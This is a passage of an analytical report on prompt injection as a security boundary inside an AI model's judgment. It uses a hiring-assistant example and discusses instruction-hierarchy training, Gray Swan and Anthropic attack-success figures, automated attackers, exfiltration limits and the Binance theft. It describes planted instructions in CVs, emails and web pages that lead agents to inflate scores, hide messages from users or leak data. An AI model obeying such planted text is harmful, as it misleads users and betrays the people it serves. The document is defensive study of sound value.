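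The code also can't tell whether an applicant's claims are true. It can record that the claim of five years' warehouse experience came from Okafor, and ensure that it affects only Okafor's score. But the quarantined model still determines how many points the claim is worth. If the score is low, recruiters may never open the applicant's file, and no policy can block that effect. The employer can limit it by changing how recruiters use the scores, for instance by having them read some low-scoring applications.

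## The model's own judgment as a security boundary

CaMeL and other designs that limit an agent's privileges take some decisions away from the model. An employer may leave them out of its hiring assistant because they take effort to build and the agent completes fewer tasks with them. Without them, if the assistant reads an applicant's portfolio page and can send email, a request planted on the page to email somebody fails only if the model doesn't carry it out.

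### What a boundary in the model's reasoning is

A boundary lies in the model's reasoning if a learned, probabilistic judgment determines whether a piece of text deserves obedience, and the model forms that judgment while reading the text. Let x be a planted passage and c the rest of the context. The boundary's weakness against x is

f(x) = P(the model carries out x | c, x; θ)

An attacker can choose x, so the average of f(x) over known attacks matters less than the highest value the attacker can find. The model also judges x partly on evidence that x itself supplies. For example, nobody can stop an applicant from writing on a portfolio page that the head of recruitment has already approved a top score, and the model weighs that claim along with everything else in its context.

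A firewall also reads data that outsiders write, such as the source and destination addresses in network traffic. But it compares a few fields with a fixed list of rules, so it gives the same result for the same traffic every time. A model samples its output at random, so the same CV might fail to change a score on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. Always taking the most probable token removes most of this randomness, but a small change of wording can still reverse the result, and no rule predicts which changes will.

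An administrator can read a firewall's rules and work out in advance what will happen to any connection. Real rule lists are long and contain mistakes, but someone can find the mistakes by reading the rules. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights this way. AI companies publish policies about which instructions their models should follow, but these policies don't show how often the models deviate from them.

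A firewall can refuse everything that no rule permits, including kinds of connection that nobody has thought of. A model learns from a finite set of examples, so its behaviour on other texts depends on how well it generalises. But the model can reject a fraudulent request because of what the request means, which a firewall can't do.

Repairs are also harder. An administrator who finds a gap can add a rule that takes effect within minutes. A developer who finds a successful attack can train the model on examples of it, but this changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The developer then has to run tests to estimate whether the attack still works and whether anything else has become worse.

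### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a training method called the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above text from tools. In one of the two kinds of training example, a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and the correct answer followed both. For instance, a recruiter's request for a justification in French doesn't conflict with the developer's scoring criteria.

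For conflicting instructions, the researchers took a task with a known good answer, inserted a lower-ranked instruction that worked against the task, and trained the model to ignore that instruction and give the original answer. The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5, also resisted some kinds of attack that its training had not included, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, turned the ranking into a written chain of command. Quoted text, attachments and tool results have no authority by default, but someone higher in the chain can grant it. A user does this by asking an assistant to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email, for example. A revision in October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models are now meant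 to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. The company says it made the change because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This may well make the models more useful, but more now depends on a judgment that planted text can influence.

The hierarchy works better against direct injection than against indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these are shares of tests passed, indirect attacks succeeded in 2.87% of tests, almost 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct attacks. One plausible explanation is that in a direct attack, a user's message conflicts with a developer's, and the software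 labels both correctly. With outside content, the model more often has to infer what the user wanted done with it, and it may also judge the content's source by its style, as in the role-confusion experiments.

### The Gray Swan competition

Companies' own scores depend on the attacks they choose to test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, opened the testing to the public in a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

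In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, reviewing code or operating a booking website, and the participant could write part of one document the agent was about to read. To succeed, the attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, a planted marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user then sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. In 39 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and in most of these another model also assessed the reply.

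Unlike most attackers, participants could see the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but a more skilled attacker could exceed it. The concealment rule also excluded attacks that worked but left traces in the reply.

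The 3.2% success rate counts every attempt, including casual ones. Participants asked for a ruling on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A small number of skilled people also had a disproportionate effect on the results, so 3.2% is not the success rate of a determined expert.

Successes on each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack could count as new. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker doesn't always need to know which model they face. Other attacks were much narrower. Gray Swan published 95 that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

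### Results for newer models

All 13 models are out of date. Gray Swan gives each participating company the data on attacks against its own models to study, and regularly updates a benchmark with results from new competitions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. With up to 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

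Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. The hiring assistant calls tools directly, so its work resembles the last and safest of these settings.

Gray Swan selected the attacks because they worked on several models. Anthropic left out models that competitors had targeted, since attacks written for a particular model tend to make it look worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that Fable 5.1 faced attacks written for other models, which are easier to resist than attacks written for it.

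Other recent results show similar progress and similar limits. When Anthropic tested browser agents without safeguards in July 2026, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic also announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

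PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's newest generation of models. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such attacks. If the claim is correct, no known benchmark had recorded a successful attack on the model until PromptArmor tested it on longer and more realistic office tasks. Developers of open-weight models also commission these tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) lists a public Gray Swan injection challenge among the outside evaluations conducted before release.

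### Why a low rate is not a closed boundary

An instruction stored in an assistant's memory gets a new chance each time the model reads it, and the same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 0.69/p attempts. That is about 8 attempts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% rate in the competition, and about 138 at Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5%. With a lower p, the attacker needs more attempts, but unless p is zero, the probability of success still approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

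Anthropic's benchmark figures allow a check of the formula.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, the last column uses a more exact rate of 0.07%, since attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 test runs. The formula fits this model almost perfectly, but five successes are too few to prove that attempts are independent. For the other two models, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts.

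The gap is much larger in an older test. The technology news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface with extended reasoning. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have had an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and near certainty well before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

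The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If scenario i has its own success probability p_i, the average over n scenarios is

S(k) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

If an attack never works in one scenario and works 35.6% of the time in another, its average success rate for a single attempt is 17.8%, as with Opus 4.6. However many attempts the attacker makes, the average can't rise above 50%, because the attack always fails in the first scenario. Success in 11 of 14 scenarios would give the 78.6%, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind do use 14.

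Real attempts also depend on each other. An attacker who sees one fail can change the next, so the tenth may be better than the first. However, Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection, and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking. An applicant who can upload one CV per vacancy gets very few tries. But if the employer's assistant runs on an open-weight model, the applicant can download the same model and practise on it unobserved, though without the employer's prompt and data.

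An attacker can also make one attempt on each of many targets. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction that somebody sends to a thousand inboxes. The expected number of successes among N targets is

N · p

whether or not the attempts are independent. Independence only affects how the successes are spread. If 10,000 applicants copied the same hidden sentence from a website, and its chance of working was 0.1%, the expected number of inflated scores would be 10. That could mean about ten successes, or it could mean a small chance that the sentence works for nearly everyone, because all the copies meet the same model in a similar context.

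### What a stronger attacker finds

The value of p depends on the attacker as well as the model, although the calculations above treat it as a property of the model alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves through search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human guidance. For a coding test, the company trained Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results for models with extended reasoning.

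| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker: scenarios beaten | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

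Opus 5 resisted more than 97% of the earlier attacker's attempts but less than 10% of the stronger one's, although the model had not changed. A firewall rule that blocks a port, by contrast, blocks it regardless of the attacker's skill. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attacks adapted to a defence could easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. That is a fair objection to reading 90.93% as a real-world rate, but it doesn't make the earlier 2.68% more credible, since both attackers had this advantage.

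Anthropic also ran the test with *probes*, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Probes therefore greatly hinder an attacker who gets one or two attempts, but have little effect if the attacker gets 200.

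The results for Fable 5.1 also show how a fix for one problem can create another. Anthropic's products check requests for signs of dangerous cybersecurity work and send some of them to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among these. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

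Zero successes in n independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.11% for the 2,826 attempts that remained after the cybersecurity check. But these attempts were not independent, and the check had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so they are not a fair sample of what Shade could do to Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it is working on how its safeguards interact.

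A separate browser test used a fuller set of safeguards, which combined probes with a second check that can block the agent's actions. With these safeguards, none of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 29 without safeguards. Professional testers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks of that kind, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

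### The comparison with social engineering

According to OpenAI, early injections could be as simple as a direct instruction added to a Wikipedia article, and models not trained on such tricks often obeyed. As models improved, attackers began to add pretexts and claims of authority. These are techniques of *social engineering*, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, as in phishing. OpenAI therefore advises companies to ask what controls a human employee would need in the agent's job, and to limit the damage if the agent is deceived anyway.

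OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but adds that such a model will not always be feasible or cost-effective for a given application. The company's products still include checks for cases in which the model is deceived.

Progress between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 fits the prediction, but other results suggest that intelligence alone is not enough. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the most vulnerable model in the competition. In Anthropic's July browser test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, although Mythos 5 is the more capable model. Training specifically against injection seems to matter at least as much as general capability.

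*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) gives reasons why models might differ from people in this respect. In the essay, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, which they attribute to instincts about what is normal, experience of whom to trust, and workplace training on procedures and approvals. People also tend to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong.

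In their view, a model has no equivalent sense of its situation, because it reduces these layers of context to similarities between texts. A chatbot will answer no if asked whether a restaurant worker should hand over the money, but it can't tell whether it is working at a restaurant or answering a hypothetical question. An unsure employee can also ask the manager, whereas developers train models to give an answer and please the user.

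The best current models reject nearly all the standard attacks, so the essay's claim that models fall for tricks that would not fool a child is too sweeping for them. People are also an imperfect standard. Schneier and Raghavan mention a caller in the 1990s and 2000s who pretended to be a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

A better objection to comparing the model with a fraud victim is that the victim usually knows a stranger is speaking and wrongly decides to trust them. A model that confuses roles may process a stranger's sentence as though its own user had written it, so teaching it to be more suspicious of strangers would not fully fix the problem.

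The comparison with a clerk also fails on scale. A fraud that works on one clerk may fail on the next, who has different experience and may have heard about the first attempt. But a thousand assistants can run on identical weights, so an attack that works on one may work on most of them. A model without stored notes also starts every conversation with no memory of previous attacks, so Shade's attempts were much like trying 200 versions of a story on a clerk who forgets each one.

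These objections don't affect OpenAI's practical advice, since limits on refunds or recipients work regardless of why the agent was deceived. They matter if a company infers from the comparison that an assistant will fail about as often as a trained employee, or that its failures will be as varied and as easy to notice.

### Whether the problem can be solved

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix because of how today's models process text. Schneier and Raghavan are less certain. They describe models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and their tendency not to stop and reconsider as an engineering deficiency, so developers could change both. They say nobody knows whether a model can be immune to prompt injection if trusted commands and untrusted inputs go through the same channel. Elsewhere in the essay they call prompt injection "an unsolvable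 problem", a stronger claim than their argument supports.

Schneier had been blunter the year before, writing that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. A strict solution would guarantee that f(x) is zero for every passage x the attacker can write. David C and Schneier mean something close to this, and Russinovich's definition of a security boundary requires it. None of the 13 models in the competition met this standard, and neither did Fable 5.1 as Anthropic deploys it. A looser solution would make successful attacks rare and limited enough for a company to accept, as companies accept some fraud against their staff. OpenAI's position is mostly about the looser kind, so OpenAI and David C could both be right.

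Falling attack success rates are evidence of progress towards the looser solution if the tests use attackers as strong as the real ones. The Shade results show how much a rate can change when the test attackers are weaker than that. The evidence would be more convincing if a model's rate stayed low as attackers gained time, computing power and knowledge of the system. So far, a stronger attacker has raised the rate for all four models in Anthropic's coding comparison.

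The impossibility argument is also limited to models that process everything through one channel. Designs such as ASIDE mark data separately inside the model, and it is an open empirical question whether further training on one of them could bring f(x) close enough to zero.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest a compromise for now, since an agent can be fast, smart or secure, but only two of these at once. For the drive-through, they would choose fast and secure, with a model trained narrowly on food orders that refers everything else to a manager. The equivalent hiring assistant would score CVs against fixed criteria and refer anything unusual to a recruiter.

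This would reduce the harm from many attacks, but the model would still be using text the applicant wrote to judge whether a CV is unusual. The employer can rely less on that judgment by having ordinary software refer certain cases automatically, such as every application that contains invisible text. A well-written false claim in visible text would still reach the model, and the applicant would have a strong reason to make it look ordinary.

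## What network and access controls still protect

A thief could get into the employer's applicant database with a recruiter's stolen password or through an unpatched server, without having to manipulate the hiring assistant. Darktrace knew of only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims in May 2026, while conventional break-ins still cause enormous losses, including about $6.3 billion at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that it is too early to talk of a shift towards attacks through inputs, and that companies should secure their passwords and servers first.

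### Replacement, addition or relocation

The claim of a shift can mean three different things:

- *Replacement:* attackers give up breaking into networks and work through inputs instead.
- *Addition:* attacks through inputs join the older ones, and organisations have to defend against both.
- *Relocation:* a model now decides whether to obey or believe the text that an organisation lets in, while the older controls remain necessary for other purposes.

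The Binance theft is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks through model inputs are replacing conventional intrusions, which should then be getting rarer or less damaging. But it is a single case and can't establish a trend. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column on the theft by the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026), describes another case, which Google published in September. An attacker inside a cloud system went after login credentials, a conventional target, but worked faster by using AI to plan, build and run the mass theft, which took under six hours.

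There is better evidence that attacks through a model's inputs add to conventional attacks than that they replace them. Five of the seven attacker models in Natanzi and Tang's survey work through prompts, documents, training data or model updates. The other two are insiders and people who tamper with software. This split doesn't show which attacks are more common, because the survey covers ordinary software flaws only where an LLM changes how an attack works or what it can achieve.

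The relevant evidence for whether a decision has moved is attacks that succeed without breaking through a conventional control. Counting attacks can't settle the question, because a count doesn't show where the decision happens. EchoLeak needed only an email, and participants in the Gray Swan competition only wrote part of a document that an agent was about to read.

Input attacks can both add to existing threats and shift where attacks happen, but these two views lead to different expectations about defence. If input attacks were only an additional threat, an organisation could hope to buy another filter to stop them. But a filter at the edge of the network usually has too little information to choose the right response to a passage if that response depends on what the passage means and what the user wanted.

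### Ordinary flaws in AI products

LLM systems run on ordinary software and have its usual flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It found that many discussions of AI security leave out familiar problems, such as outdated components, weak encryption and passwords left in source code.

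One AI service processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious file could make the service send requests to internal systems that the uploader could not reach directly. As with the compiler in Hardy's story, an attacker could use the service's own access. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

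The malicious file was also an input, and it arrived through an upload feature that the service needed. But the fault was in conventional code, so an update could remove it, whereas no update exists that stops a model from sometimes following instructions in a CV. The isolation also limits what an attacker could do with the next flaw in the same component.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a flaw that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, because the traffic revealed the lengths of the tokens. Fixing it required sending the data more securely, not training the model differently.

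An agent's authority can make an ordinary bug more serious. Manifold Security, which discovered the forged-click flaw in Claude for Chrome, rated its severity high by default. According to Constantin, the rating rose to critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the extension could then silently read the user's email.

Attackers can also tamper with AI software before anyone installs it. Natanzi and Tang list altered weights, unsafe loading code and vulnerable packages among the risks, and recommend loading models in a sandbox. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that in June a Binance engineer downloaded malicious software that was supposed to install a popular AI coding tool. The malware attacked the engineer's computer and did not depend on a model misinterpreting its input.

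The experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues shows that conventional security flaws are a real problem in AI products, but they don't say how many of their findings were conventional. Attackers can also combine these flaws with attacks through the model's inputs. In one operation, the red team used prompt injection to learn about a product's internal functions and generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private user data. Stricter limits on what the script could reach might have stopped the theft without any change to the model.

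This is a strong argument for patching and isolation, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't think they make the model trustworthy. They advise designers to assume that an LLM given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. Even if an employer patches every server, its assistant can still raise a score because of an instruction on a portfolio page.

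They do expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the *buffer overflow*, a flaw in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for. The excess can overwrite neighbouring memory, and in the worst case the computer runs an attacker's data as code. Buffer overflows were a leading threat in the early 2000s. Developers never eliminated them, but layers of defence have made them much harder to exploit.

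The comparison is encouraging, but one of those layers has no full equivalent in language models. It lets the operating system mark a region of memory as data, and the processor then won't run anything stored there. ASIDE gives a model a similar label for data, but the model can still follow instructions in text that carries the label. For now, defences against injection have to depend more on limiting the damage.

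### Weights, credentials and training pipelines

Network and access controls also help protect the model itself from theft. RAND, a US research institute, studied in 2024 how AI companies could secure their model weights. Someone who steals the weights benefits from the developer's investment in data, algorithms and computing power without paying for it, and can run the model without the developer's logins, monitoring or usage limits.

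The report identifies 38 methods of attack in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists running unauthorised code first, for instance through an unpatched flaw, then misusing existing credentials. Both are standard ways to break into any company. *Securing AI Model Weights*, an account by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report estimates which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and defines five levels of security for developers to work towards.

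Conventional controls protect the weights θ, the system prompt s, and any part of the training data D that the developer keeps on its own machines. An intruder who gets past them has a much easier task than someone who plants text from outside. An intruder who can edit the corpus after filtering doesn't face the 0.13% odds that Graf and colleagues estimated for text on a random web page, and one who can edit the system prompt doesn't need prompt injection.

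Stolen weights would also help attackers plan later attacks through inputs. Attackers can already practise on open-weight models without anyone watching, and a thief could do the same with a closed model. Network and access controls therefore also help defend against prompt injection, at least for companies that keep their weights secret.

A user can try to copy a model without breaking in, by using its answers to build an imitation. Natanzi and Tang list this attack, *model extraction*, among those open to someone who sends many queries. Each query looks like legitimate traffic, so the defences are to limit the number of queries and monitor for unusual patterns. The imitation may be poor, though, and the attacker doesn't get the original weights.

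Protecting the weights keeps them secret and unaltered, but the model can still follow an instruction planted in a CV or treat a forged reference as genuine. The employer in the running example rents its model, so it doesn't hold any weights. It has to protect its applicant database and the credentials for its model account, and rely on the AI company for the rest.

### Stopping data on the way out

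An attacker who wants private data has to get it out of the system as well as mislead the model. Once someone has planted an instruction, the chance of a loss is

P(loss) = P(read) · P(followed | read) · P(sent out | followed)

Training the model to resist injection lowers the chance that it follows an injected instruction. Limits on outgoing traffic, usually a firewall that permits connections only to approved addresses, lower the chance that an instruction the model follows will send data out. Suppose that second chance is only 1%. If a stronger attacker raises the chance that the model follows the instruction from 3% to 90%, the chance of a loss each time the model reads it rises from 0.03% to 0.9%, which is still small.

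The firewall checks where the data is going, so more persuasive wording in a planted instruction doesn't help the attacker. Unlike better training, the firewall also lowers the worst case W from the section on authority, because the assistant can no longer send data to an arbitrary address.

Lee recommends restrictions of this kind. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need access to every customer's file or the ability to send material to any address, and Lee says companies should grant permission to view, change, draft and send separately. Lee also says it is not enough to tell the model to ignore outside commands, and that the system should limit the damage if the model follows them anyway. The column makes a legal argument and reports no tests, but its advice agrees with David C's and OpenAI's.

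A list of approved addresses can't stop every leak. The hiring assistant has to write to applicants, so their email addresses are approved. If a planted instruction makes the assistant send Okafor another candidate's interview notes, the firewall will let the message through. Blocking it requires software that tracks who may read which data, as CaMeL does with its tags. An agent's ordinary connection to its model provider can also carry stolen data, as *Attestation is All You Need* describes.

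In other attacks, no data leaves the network. A higher score and the interview booking that follows both stay in the employer's database. The hidden contract deadline in the Gray Swan competition involved no suspicious traffic either. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer's email makes an assistant include a malicious link in its summary. A network filter might block the site if the user clicks, but by then the user has already received a misleading answer.

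Logging helps after an attack. If the employer records which documents the assistant read, which tools it used and who approved each action, an investigator can trace a strange score to the page that caused it. The employer can then rescore the affected applications. Lee adds that companies should limit how much personal information these logs contain and how long they keep them, since the logs can become a target too. Logs are most useful when someone can undo the harm and when the harm is noticeable enough to prompt an investigation.

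### The Binance theft

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Greig both summarise the incident report that Binance published on 3 November. Their accounts give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What happened at Binance |
|---|---|---|
| June | Infected an engineer's computer with the false installer | Staff found the malware, replaced the computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues |
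| September | Invented a company, interviewed a second engineer and sent him a coding test that contained malware | Security software on his computer missed it |
| 20 October | Used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | The attackers removed traces of how they had got in |
| 29 October | Used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers | 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left five wallets within four minutes, and other currencies followed |

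The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys to its wallets. The attackers did not need the keys, because they could submit transfers to a service already authorized to make them.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. He lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. In his view, security experts have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but few have asked what attackers could do with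 the AI tools their victims already use.

Segal has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews, because Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls. His list still summarises the published findings fairly, and it supports the sceptic, because most of the weaknesses were the kind that device controls and least privilege address. Binance responded accordingly by rebuilding the affected systems, retiring the stolen credentials and tightening its controls on devices and wallets, though it also expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

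The tool's role is unclear. Constantin reports only that the attackers used it together with the engineer's computer to reach the two developers' systems. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which Greig quotes, could mean that the attackers altered the tool, used it through the engineer's account or gave it misleading text. The first two would be failures of conventional security, and only the third would be an attack through the model's inputs. In each case, the attackers already controlled an employee's computer when they used the tool, so this isn't an example of prompt injection replacing a break-in.

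The theft also shows the limits of monitoring. Binance received an alert after the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, but $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left the platform, followed by about 50 more transactions. The company said it lost time working out how to revoke access during the theft. The day before the report, Lee had recommended that companies prepare a "kill switch" to cut off their AI agents' access at once. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

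The fake interview succeeded because an engineer believed it. A firewall could not have detected that the company did not exist, nor can it detect a forged reference sent to the hiring assistant. Segal doubts that employees can learn to spot such interviews reliably, and recommends running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This protects the real computer even if the user notices nothing wrong. The employer could also open applicants' attachments this way to contain any malware, but the text of the CV would still have to go to the model.
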